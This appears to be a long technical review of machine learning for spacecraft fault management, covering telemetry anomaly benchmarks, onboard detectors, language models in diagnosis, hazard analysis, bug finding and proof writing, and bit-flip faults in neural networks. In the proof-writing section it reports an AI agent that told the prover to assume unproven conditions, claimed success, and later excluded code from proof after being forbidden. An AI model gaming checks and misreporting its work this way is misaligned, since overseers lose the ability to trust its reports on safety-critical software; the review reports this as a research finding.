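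ESA also ran a public competition on Mission 1. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that extracted short, characteristic shapes from labelled anomalies and searched each channel for similar ones. Further models then combined the results across channels. The entry came first, with 0.931, on the part of the test data for which entrants could see their scores, and third, with 0.853, on the hidden part. Another version of the method scored 0.856 on the visible part and 0.900 on the hidden part. Differences of less than 0.1 between detectors may therefore reflect which events happened to be in the test data.

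### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Put side by side, the results look like a league table:

| Detector | Learned from | Channels | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Kotowski and colleagues | First half of mission | All | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Best of Kotowski and colleagues | First half of mission | 6 or 11 | 0.786 | 0.949 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Previous month, no labels | All | 0.700 | 0.698 |
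| Graph attention network of Nguyen and colleagues | Labelled events | All | 0.781 | 0.172 |
| Graph attention network of Nguyen and colleagues | Labelled events | 6 or 11 | 0.055 | 0.547 |
| Allegrini and Pompei, hidden part | Labelled events | All | 0.853 | not tested |

But the detectors were not all tested on the same events. Alcarria and colleagues tested theirs from the second month of each mission, whereas the benchmark uses only the second half. Their detector scored above 0.9 early in Mission 1, when many events of the same type occurred close together, and later settled between 0.7 and 0.8. Those early events do not raise the score of a detector tested only on the second half.

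Nguyen and colleagues also give a different formula for precision, which leaves out the true-negative correction and so would not penalise long false alarms. On all Mission 1 channels, their graph attention network had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63. Their own formula for accuracy would then give 0.56, but they report 0.98, probably because they scored short windows of telemetry rather than whole events. Most windows are normal, so accuracy would be high even for a poor detector, and one long anomaly would count many times.

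More telemetry channels create more chances for false alarms, but they also contain more events and more context for finding them. A fair ranking would need every team to use the same channels, test period, rule for merging alarms and scoring program.

### Running a detector on board

A detector on board a satellite could react without waiting for the data to reach the ground, but it has to share a small computer with the satellite's other software. Alcarria and colleagues' autoencoder needed about 8 gigabytes of memory for its monthly retraining. A typical CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre units, has 16 megabytes, about one five-hundredth of that.

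A network that finishes its training on the ground can be far smaller. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) built a forecasting detector for the six-channel group from Mission 1. They tried more than 50 variants of the network and picked one that balanced accuracy against the number of calculations. This cut memory use from about 2 megabytes to 59 kilobytes and the number of calculations by 99.4 percent. These figures are estimates from a software tool, not measurements on flight hardware.

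The small version missed nearly 40 percent more events than the large one, though its score fell only from 0.927 to 0.888. Precision stayed above 99 percent, so all of the loss was in recall, which fell from 72.3 to 61.6 percent. Goetze and colleagues argue that operators usually prefer a missed anomaly to a false alarm because the spacecraft's own fault protection provides basic safety. That is reasonable as long as the ordinary range checks and safe mode stay in place, but it would not justify replacing them with the detector.

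A 2026 preprint, *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management*, ran a detector on a real microcontroller connected to a simulated satellite. A small neural network with 665 weights looked for faults in the attitude control system, and a second, simpler model then identified the faulty channel. Together they took up 17 kilobytes of storage. Running both models and the attitude controller took an average of 88 milliseconds of the satellite's 100-millisecond control cycle.

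The detector found 94.75 percent of faulty windows, and about 95 percent of its alarms were correct. However, nearly half of the windows in the simulated data contained a fault. Those figures imply that about 5 percent of normal windows also raised an alarm. At that rate, if only one window in a thousand were faulty, about 2 percent of alarms would be correct. That share might be higher, because some of the false alarms may have come from windows in which a fault had just ended. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the detector would raise on a satellite in orbit.

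A false alarm also does more harm if the spacecraft acts on it, since the mission can lose a week to an unnecessary safe mode. A detector with 1.4 false alarms a day could still help choose which data to send to Earth first, but it would be unfit to trigger safe mode by itself.

### Which wheel is faulty?

An alarm is more useful if it indicates where to look. ESA's operators told Kotowski and colleagues that they want to know first which subsystem is affected and then which channels. The channel with the largest reconstruction error may not be the faulty one. An autoencoder rebuilds each channel with help from the others, so a fault in one can spoil the reconstruction of several. In the example of the worn bearing, the speed and the current had the same error, although only the current was abnormal.

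Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, examined the network's internal workings instead. They trained an autoencoder on telemetry from the four reaction wheels of an ESA satellite, using four channels per wheel, and added artificial faults, such as noise, spikes and constant offsets, to normal data. The autoencoder detected these faults almost perfectly, but the added disturbances were as strong as the signals, and an early fault may be much weaker.

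To explain an alarm, the team further compressed the numbers in the network's middle layer and sorted the results into 50 clusters. They then counted how often each cluster occurred with each type of fault, and with a fault in each wheel. For a new alarm, they could find the nearest clusters and look up the most probable fault type and faulty wheel. This takes little computing power and avoids adding a second neural network that would itself need explaining.

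The method identified the type of fault fairly well when the fault affected all the wheels at once, but it was worse at identifying which wheel was faulty. It usually found the right wheel for spikes and noise, but for the other types it was strongly biased towards the first wheel. An operator who trusted it might switch off a healthy wheel and keep using the faulty one. Capelli and colleagues regard finding this bias as a benefit of their method, since it revealed a weakness in the autoencoder that was not apparent from the near-perfect detection results. They also tried the method on one real anomaly, where it indicated an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry.

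Explanations can also disagree with each other. *An Interpretable Anomaly Detection and Identification Framework for Onboard ADCS Fault Management* uses two standard methods to measure which sensors mattered most to three other fault detectors, all based on decision trees. The first method gave 65 to 83 percent of the weight to the Sun sensors and the electromagnets that turn the satellite. The second ranked the magnetometers highest for two of the three detectors, with 59 and 70 percent. The preprint argues for the second method because the first tends to overrate groups of similar channels. Either method explains why a detector raised an alarm, but the sensor that most influenced the detector isn't necessarily the one that has failed.

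### From anomaly to diagnosis

An anomaly detector reports only that telemetry is unusual, and finding out what has failed is harder. In the microcontroller experiment, the detection stage scored about 95 percent on a measure that weights precision and recall equally, while the stage that identified the faulty channel averaged 75 percent. A larger network reached 88 percent but needed 517 kilobytes, more than the team could spare.

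*Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (Politecnico di Milano, 2025) suggests dividing the work between simple rules and learned classifiers. The researchers simulated a small satellite with a gyroscope, a Sun sensor and a magnetometer, and injected six types of fault. They compared learned classifiers with a rule that raised an alarm when a signal left its limits or its recent variation became unusually large or small. The rule caught nearly everything except slow drifts, but the researchers had tuned it carefully to the same simulator. The classifiers were less reliable at the same task, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers were not robust enough to be used alone.

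The classifiers did better when they received only faulty signals and had to sort them into four types of fault. In one simulation, the magnetometer became erratic after 44 seconds. The rule raised an alarm almost at once and activated a neural network, which first classified the fault as spikes, then correctly as erratic behaviour from 46 seconds onwards. With this arrangement, a mistake by the network can't suppress the alarm, but it could still lead to the wrong recovery.

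A correct label such as "drift" is only part of a diagnosis, because it describes the shape of a signal rather than its cause. A gyroscope may drift because it is warming up, which may need no action, or because its electronics are failing, which may call for a spare. Livingstone, the program that flew on Deep Space 1, could connect a fault to a component and a repair because engineers had given it a model of the spacecraft. The ESA benchmark can't test that kind of reasoning, because nobody outside the agency knows what the benchmark's channels measure.

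To catch faults the rule would miss, the Milan researchers trained another network to recognize drift in the satellite's estimated turning rates. It detected a drifting actuator within a few seconds without using the actuator's own signal. But it was trained on 420 simulated examples of that fault, so, like a hand-written rule, it depended on engineers anticipating the fault.

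## Language models in fault analysis and software checking

Language models can read manuals, source code and old fault reports as well as telemetry, so they may suggest causes that nobody listed in advance. When engineers use them on the ground, they usually have time to check an answer before it affects the vehicle. How far they can rely on such a tool then depends at least as much on how well they check its answers as on the model.

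### A rover route planned on Earth

In December 2025 Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so drivers can't steer it live. They send it waypoints and see the result later. For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints. According to NASA, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

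Before sending the commands, engineers at JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the simulation predicted the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the route. The engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. For example, the drivers adjusted the route at a narrow corridor between sand ripples because they had ground-level images that Claude had not seen. NASA describes the route as created without human route planners, which is a better description of Claude's draft than of the plan sent to Mars.

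Sand can strand a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. A simulator can check a route only against its terrain data, so the drivers' extra images were a useful second check. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve planning time. Two drives are too few to compare its routes with those of human drivers.

### Diagnosing an anomaly

The most informative recent test of diagnosis comes from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. When a truck malfunctions, engineers may have only a brief ticket and a recording of several gigabytes, far too much for a language model to read. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) used ordinary programs to pick out unusual signals and a language model to condense them into a timeline. Several agents (language models that can use tools such as code search) worked from that timeline separately. For example, one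 built a fault tree, while another traced messages through the code. The system ranked an explanation higher if several agents had reached it independently.

The team tried this on 12 past incidents, hiding the eventual fixes, and compared the group of agents with a single agent using the same model and tools. The group's top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, and the single agent's did in 8. The group cost $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94. With so few incidents, a difference of two could be due to chance.

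The agents had more trouble explaining the fault than finding the file. Two engineers compared the group's explanations with the known fixes. The first engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases, and the second did so in only 4. In 3 cases the agents named the right file or module, but both engineers rejected every explanation.

Another typical error was to adopt the theory of the person who wrote the ticket. One truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto the ramp. The software searched for impassable terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software missed the edge. The person who wrote the ticket had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. In the group, only one agent had access to the theory.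 A different agent found the real cause, but its explanation ranked only third because no other agent had found it.

No engineers worked on the incidents unaided, so the study can't show whether the agents save time or improve diagnosis.

The evidence for spacecraft and aircraft is weaker. *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for automatic satellite recovery, summarises a benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models performed reasonably well on single signals but failed on many channels at once. Giving them relevant documents did not help. Documents may help more when another program has already interpreted the signals. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a separate neural network classified engine faults and a language model wrote the reports. The language model covered 34 percent of the expected chains of cause and effect from its own knowledge,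 and 71 percent when given the failure modes and effects analysis. But the score measures coverage of chains from that kind of analysis, so the document gave the model some of the answers.

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype to help astronauts diagnose faults without waiting for help from Earth. The paper shows that the prototype's parts work together but leaves measuring any diagnostic benefit to future work. No one has yet properly measured whether a language model helps people diagnose real spacecraft faults.

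### Drafting hazard analyses

Before designing a safety function, engineers list what could go wrong and rate how dangerous each event would be. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses three ratings: severity (S, up to 3), exposure to the situation (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3, where 3 is the hardest for a driver to control). If none is zero, their sum gives the safety class. A sum of 10 means class D, the strictest, 9 means class C, 8 means class B and 7 means class A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

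Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, compared nine language models with certified engineers on this task. Their 3,000 cases came from industrial projects and all concerned one malfunction, a car that produces drive force without a command, in varying traffic and weather. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of events was 0.20 out of 1. Typically, a model described the malfunction correctly but omitted an important detail, such as a bend or a slippery surface. Some models may have been faulted for omitting details they weren't given. In one published example, the engineers describe the car as going downhill and the researchers fault the model for missing context, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope.

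The models were also poor at assigning safety classes. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A few fixed rules, based on details such as the difference in speed between two vehicles, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Many of the errors came from rating controllability. In one case, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated this S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8, or class B. A model chose C3 instead of C1, which raised the sum to 10 and the class to D. Overrating a hazard like this would waste money on needless precautions. Underrating one is more dangerous, and it was common. Overall, the models assigned ordinary quality management to 15 percent of the events that needed a safety class. This rose to 41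 percent when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first.

Stronger models have appeared since and may rate risks better, but a better model would not solve the problem of omissions. Checking every hazard on a list does not reveal the ones that are missing, and a polished list may make reviewers less suspicious. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, found that text-comparison algorithms could not distinguish engineering documents written by carefully prompted AI from experts' work, yet the AI documents had serious flaws that could be hard to detect.

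The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* reports that language models speed up the drafting of failure lists and suggest new entries, but rate risks inconsistently. No one seems to have measured well whether engineers overlook more or fewer hazards when they start from a model's draft. Until someone does, it seems safer for engineers to write their own list first and then ask the model for additions, so that the model's omissions do less harm.

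### Finding bugs in flight code

A reported bug is easier to check than a hazard list, because someone can try to trigger it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Mission (Im)Possible* for PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source drone autopilots. One agent reads the code and proposes a flaw, a second writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third examines the log to see whether the flaw appeared. The system found 105 previously unknown logic flaws, which the team confirmed by hand.

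One flaw in PX4 involves the altitude of the drone's home point. If home is at 100 metres and the next waypoint is 50 metres above it, the drone flies towards 150 metres. If the operator corrects the home altitude to 120 metres during the flight, the code that checks for arrival uses 170 metres, but the steering code still uses 150. The drone never registers that it has arrived and may circle indefinitely. Nothing crashes and every number is plausible, so a tool that looks for crashes or overflows would miss the flaw.

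In a small preliminary study, the team gave four models three attempts each at finding this flaw. Given the full source files, none found it, and they reported simpler problems such as integer overflow. Given only the relevant fragments, GPT-5.4 found it every time. That task is easier because whoever chose the fragments already knew where the flaw was. The full system instead uses conventional program analysis to trace each command through the code and collect the fragments it touches.

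The 105 flaws are real, but the count doesn't show how many remain, and code may still have flaws when an agent reports none.

### Writing code with proofs

A language model can also write a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can be trustworthy even if the model isn't, just as anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without knowing how someone found the factors.

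In a proof assistant such as Coq, a component called the kernel accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If a model invents an intermediate result, or lemma, the kernel rejects the proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 try each lemma up to 30 times, returning the error message after every failure. The model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs with parallel tasks. Further checks stopped it from altering a lemma or marking one as proved without a proof.

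Unlike Iris, which is a general tool, seL4 is the core of an operating system meant for critical uses. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a smaller, specially trained model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6 percent of a set of seL4 theorems. An earlier trained model had proved less than 10 percent. The new system reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71 percent on average. In both studies, people had already written the statements to be proved.

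Mistakes in choosing those statements can go unnoticed. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, along with most of the specifications. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions, but for much of the software these ruled out only run-time errors such as overflow. In one program, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had stated the correct order as a property to prove. The mistake was discovered when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with independently written software.

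When the agent could not prove some conditions, it also told the prover to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed this and forbade it, but the agent later excluded code from proof in many places. Human review was still necessary, though it took little time. For one encryption scheme, Philipp compares about six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Counting review and preparation lowers the ratio to about 20 to 1. This is a single comparison, and none of the software controlled a vehicle.

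A proof can cover very little of what a control law must do. For example, a proof that the InnoCube satellite's program never overflows would also hold if the program lacked the sign factor that makes the satellite take the shorter turn. To rule out that mistake, someone has to specify the shorter turn as a requirement. There is no good measurement yet of how well language models write control software together with proofs. *CASP* (2025) mentions an early attempt at safety-critical car software that produced partly verifiable code, but in only a few case studies.

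### When a tool needs its own evidence

Aviation rules already cover the risk that an engineer's tool makes a mistake nobody notices. If a tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody checks its output, the developers must supply evidence that the tool works. This is called tool qualification, and the main guidance for it is DO-330.

The evidence needed to qualify a software tool depends on the harm its mistakes could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* explains that the first category covers tools whose output becomes part of the flight software, such as code generators, because they can insert a fault. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* puts tools that measure test coverage in a less demanding category because they can only fail to reveal a fault. A middle category covers tools whose results engineers use to justify skipping other work. There are five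 qualification levels. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says the strictest level approaches the rigour required of the most critical flight software.

A model needs its own qualification if it replaces engineers' review of code, but not if it drafts code that they review and test in full. Qualifying a model to replace review would be difficult because its developers would have to specify what it must do and show that it does so. "Find the hazards" is hardly a testable requirement, and a new version of the model would need new evidence.

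Qualifying the checker is more practical. Philipp switched from one company's model to another's during the project and saw no change in quality, because the same prover checked the output of both. Where the only checker is a person, the exemption for reviewed output is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the reviewer will notice mistakes, but a reviewer could easily miss the kind of flaws that Topcu and colleagues describe.

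### Why repairs take longer than discoveries

When engineers change certified software, the evidence used to certify it still describes the old version. They have to work out which requirements and other parts of the program the change could affect, review those again, and repeat the relevant tests, including some on the real hardware. Approval can therefore take weeks, even for a one-line repair.

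Skipping these steps is risky because repairs are often wrong or incomplete. NASA's core Flight System, a software framework for spacecraft, includes a Health and Safety application that monitors other programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15352* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported on 16 July that a routine telemetry request could crash this application. Two weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18064* (2026) reported that the fix was incomplete, because a second mistake of the same type could still crash the application and reset the processor.

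AI can find faults faster than engineers can safely remove them. If a tool finds 105 flaws in a month and a team can verify five repairs a month, the team will need 21 months to finish. Combining repairs into one release reduces testing but delays the repairs that are ready first. A long list of flaws can also cast doubt on the process that produced the software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lets companies keep using a process based on the previous version of the standard only if the process has no known deficiencies, including any that problem reports have exposed.

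An AI tool from AISLE found a flaw in CryptoLib, which protects communications between spacecraft and Earth. Fort reports in *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* that a fix followed within four days. But *The Patch You Can’t Push* points out that NASA could patch CryptoLib as ordinary ground software, while a flaw in a satellite's flight code might remain for months.

Language models can also speed up writing repairs. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated constellations of 16 to 64 satellites. The agents restored 192 of 224 faulty applications within ten minutes, compared with 124 for the best rival method. Each repair had to pass tests on the ground before delivery and be validated again after any further change. The ten minutes did not include the reviews and hardware tests that certified flight software needs.

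Proofs can shorten part of that work. Philipp's full set took hours to run, and a computer can repeat it after every change without anyone rereading the code. Engineers would still have to decide whether the old specification suits the repaired program and test the program on the vehicle's own computer.

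## Bit flips inside a neural network

A proof about a program holds only while the computer runs the program correctly, and the same goes for a test of a neural network. A particle can flip a bit in a weight as easily as in any other stored number. The harm depends heavily on which bit flips and how the computer stores the weight.

### One weight in two formats

Most networks are trained with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and 23 give the digits, or mantissa. A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, and because the format adds 127 to every exponent, the computer stores the exponent as 126. Flipping the exponent's highest bit adds 128, so the stored exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

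Small onboard computers often use 8-bit integers instead. Each weight is then stored as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. If a step is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping the highest bit changes the stored number to −78, which makes the weight −0.78. This shift of 128 steps is the largest that a single flip can cause.

| Format | Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
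| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer | Highest | −0.78 |
| 8-bit integer | Second-highest | 1.14 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest | 0.51 |

Suppose this weight multiplies an input of 1 in a neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer, and the neuron's other inputs add 0.2. Without a fault, the sum is 0.7. If the fault changes the integer weight to −0.78, the sum is −0.58. If the layer replaces negative values with zero, the next layer then receives 0 instead of 0.7, which may change the final answer. If the other inputs added −0.6 instead, the neuron would pass on 0 with or without the fault, so the layer would mask the error. Multiplying the faulty weight by an input of 0 also masks the error, even when the weight is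 1.7 × 10³⁸.

When the input is 1, the huge floating-point weight dominates the sum. In the next layer, neurons that give this value a positive weight produce enormous outputs and those that give it a negative weight produce zero, almost regardless of the data given to the network. If a further multiplication exceeds the largest number the format can hold, the result becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so NaNs can spread to every output.

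An 8-bit network usually adds up its products in 32 bits, and it may also store the constants it adds to those sums in 32 bits. A flip in one of these 32-bit values can change it by up to two billion steps, although later rounding and clipping to 8 bits remove some of the error.

### Why the fault is hard to notice

In ordinary software, a corrupted value may crash the program by sending it to the wrong instruction or an invalid memory address, which reveals the fault. A typical network does the same multiplications in the same order whatever its weights are, so with a corrupted weight it still finishes on time and never triggers a watchdog timer. Its output is still a valid label or a torque within the wheel's limits. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes this as silent data corruption, in which a fault returns a valid but wrong value without an exception, a NaN or a crash.

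The most extreme errors are among the easiest to detect, because a program can check for infinity and NaN. But a test for "greater than the limit" misses NaN, because that comparison is always false. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) describes a similar mistake in the study's own analysis code, which ignored non-finite results and understated detection by up to 14 percentage points.

### What fault-injection experiments measure

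Researchers study these faults by causing them on purpose. They run a network on test inputs, record its outputs, flip a bit, run it again and compare. They can flip the bit in software, in a simulation of the chip's circuits, or in real hardware with a particle beam or an electromagnetic pulse. Real hardware gives more realistic faults, but a simulation lets researchers trace each error from where it started. The result is usually the probability that a given flip does harm. To get a failure rate, engineers multiply that probability by how often flips occur.

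Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an 8-bit accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic in networks. They flipped one randomly chosen bit during each run. The most vulnerable part was the 32-bit register that accumulates sums:

| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Flips in that register that changed the answer |
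|---|---|---|
| Simple three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | up to about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | up to about 2.5% |
| LeNet, small colour photographs | 70.8% | up to 30% |

Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the answer. Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's better result on digits to redundancy in the network, and its worse result on photographs to a smaller margin between the right answer and the next best. Three networks are too few to separate these causes, but the results show that the same type of network can tolerate bit flips much better on one task than on another.

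In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) stored four image classifiers on a real memory chip, in four number formats, and disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses. A single pulse almost completely destroyed the accuracy of the floating-point versions, mainly by creating NaNs. The 8-bit version of one large network, VGG-11, still put the right label first for about 70 percent of images, close to what an undamaged VGG-11 usually scores. The experiment tested resistance to sabotage, and one pulse can corrupt many bytes, so it is much harsher than a typical particle strike.

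*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) reports the effects of 155,000 single-bit flips in a network that labels each pixel of a road scene as a class such as road, sky or vegetation. The last layer adds one constant per class. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one of these constants made the network assign that class to every pixel or to none, and on average about a third of pixels changed label. Elsewhere in the network, numbers between 1 and 2 were especially dangerous because the same flip turns them into NaN ("not a number").

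The team also pruned the network, removing 99 percent of its parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. The pruned version was more sensitive to each flip because a larger share of its remaining parameters mattered, but it also has only a hundredth as many bits for particles to hit.

### Do networks tolerate faults naturally?

Engineers often say that neural networks naturally tolerate faults, and there is good evidence that most random flips do little harm. Many land in low-order bits, in unimportant weights or in values that a later layer discards. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that a flip in any bit of the deepest layers of their 8-bit network did not change a single output pixel.

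But this tolerance is an average, and a vehicle acts on individual outputs. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested networks that find cars, pedestrians and other objects in images. One flip could add more than 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90 percent of the real ones. The usual accuracy score pools the objects from all images, so it can hide such an event. In a test of 1,000 images with ten objects each, missing nine pedestrians in front of a car in one image would lower the share of objects found by only 0.09 percentage points.

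Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 13 deliberately chosen flips among 93 million weight bits were enough to make an 8-bit network malfunction. Particles in orbit flip bits at random, so this result is of little use for estimating the failure rate there. It does disprove any general claim that a network can tolerate a handful of flips.

The harm from a bit flip also depends on how long the fault lasts. A flip in an intermediate result corrupts one calculation. If it made the controller on the InnoCube satellite command full torque for a one-second cycle, the satellite would end up turning at nearly 3 degrees per second, and the controller could brake it over the following cycles. A flipped weight stays wrong until something rewrites it, so it also corrupts the later calculations the controller needs to correct the satellite's motion.

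### Protecting the weights and the arithmetic

Error-correcting memory, the obvious defence for stored weights, repairs single bit flips and takes an eighth more storage, but cheap computers for small satellites often lack it. It also can't correct faults in the circuits that do the multiplying.

A checksum can catch errors in those circuits. For example, a layer with two neurons, whose weights are (1, 2) and (3, 4), turns the inputs 5 and 7 into the outputs 19 and 43, which add up to 62. Adding the weights first, to get (4, 6), and then calculating 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 gives the same total. If a fault turns 43 into 59, the outputs add up to 78 instead of 62, which reveals the error. For a layer with 200 inputs and 200 neurons, the check adds 200 multiplications to the layer's 40,000.

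The check can catch a flipped weight only if the computer added up the weights before the flip. Suppose the 3 has flipped to 7 in memory, so the outputs total 82. Sums stored before the flip give an expected total of 62, and the mismatch reveals the error. Sums calculated from the damaged weights are (8, 6), which give an expected total of 82, so the check misses the flip.

With integers, the two totals agree exactly unless something is wrong. Floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. Khosla tested the check on large matrices in a 16-bit format, with the tolerance set for one false alarm per million matrix products. It caught 76 percent of single flips in exponent bits, short of Khosla's 90 percent target, and none in the three lowest bits. Those low-order flips changed a number by about 3 percent at most, so the missed exponent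 flips are the bigger concern. Khosla also cites work by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues in which a checksum missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty data-centre machines.

Another defence limits activations, the values that neurons pass on. Engineers record the largest value each layer produces in normal use and cap later values at that maximum, which would reduce 1.7 × 10³⁸ to perhaps 6. This adds almost no overhead, but it can't correct a wrong value inside the normal range. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, argue that capping works better for networks that choose a label than for networks that output a quantity, where the exact size of each value matters. In their tests on 8-bit networks that output a quantity, capping removed only about 2 percent of the extra error that flips caused. A satellite controller that outputs torques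 is also a network of this type.

Running the whole network twice and comparing the answers catches most temporary faults in the arithmetic, but it doubles the computation. It misses a bit flip in a stored weight, because both runs use the corrupted weight and produce the same wrong answer.

Protecting only selected parts of a network takes fewer resources than protecting all of it. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes keeping three copies of only the most critical weights and taking a majority vote among them. For language models, Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, suggest leaving checksums off layers that expand the number of values, because those layers tend to dampen errors. They also suggest generating the first word of an answer twice, because every later word builds on it.

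The savings depend on identifying the parts that matter. Ma and Bloom calculated that the highest bit accounted for 56 percent of the damage from single flips in their networks. Protecting only that bit takes 2 percent more memory, compared with 12.5 percent for full error correction. When damage was light, protecting that bit typically left 64 percent of the extra error, while full error correction left 49 percent.

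### Safe-NEureka

A satellite may use the same chip to sort cloudy pictures from clear ones, where an occasional mistake is harmless, and to avoid collisions, where it isn't. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator that can switch between two modes from one job to the next. In the fast mode, its two halves work on different parts of a layer. In the redundant mode, both halves do the same calculation one clock cycle apart and the chip compares the results. If they differ, it repeats only that part of the layer, which added about 6 percent to the running time in one small test layer.

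The team injected 100,000 faults per test into a simulation of the chip's circuits. Without protection, 6.5 to 7.6 percent of the faults left a wrong result in memory. The redundant mode reduced this to between 0.20 and 0.25 percent. The protected chip is 15 percent larger. On a typical layer, the fast mode does 5 percent less work per second than the original design and 11 percent less per unit of energy. The redundant mode does 48 percent less work per second and 53 percent less per unit of energy.

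Three copies of the controller vote in both modes, although the controller is a small part of the chip. The tests support that choice, because faults in an unprotected controller mostly made it skip steps and deliver a wrong answer. They seldom made it hang, so a watchdog timer would have missed most of them. The redundant mode can't detect a weight that is already wrong when it arrives, because both halves receive the same weights and will compute the same wrong result. The design relies on error-correcting memory to prevent this. Nobody has yet reported testing the chip under radiation.

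### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom's method, published in October 2026, is for computers without error-correcting memory. It needs no spare copy of the weights, because training builds redundancy into them. A penalty during training pushes each neuron's weights towards a pattern that 32 fixed cosine waves can almost reproduce. When the network runs, the software fits the waves to the stored weights and looks for weights that are far from their fitted values. It then repeats the fit without these suspicious weights and replaces them with the new fitted values. The software can recalculate the waves from a formula at any time. It also repairs the neurons' sums in a similar way, which catches some of the damage the first check missed.

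They tested this on six small networks that predict quantities such as the remaining life of a jet engine. The repaired networks typically tolerated about twice as many flipped bits as unprotected ones before their error rose by 5 percent, compared with 1.6 times as many for networks with ordinary error correction. At a 50 percent rise in error, the repaired networks still had a twofold advantage, but error correction had almost none because too many words by then contained several flips.

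The repairs roughly double the arithmetic, and more than double it on the smallest network. The training penalty usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but a network that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a hot surface properly started with 12 percent more error than the unprotected version. Ma and Bloom estimate that this network could spend six years in low Earth orbit before its error rose by another 5 percent, compared with 1.7 years for the unprotected one. But its initial error would already be too high for a designer who could accept only 5 percent more error than that of the undamaged, unprotected network.

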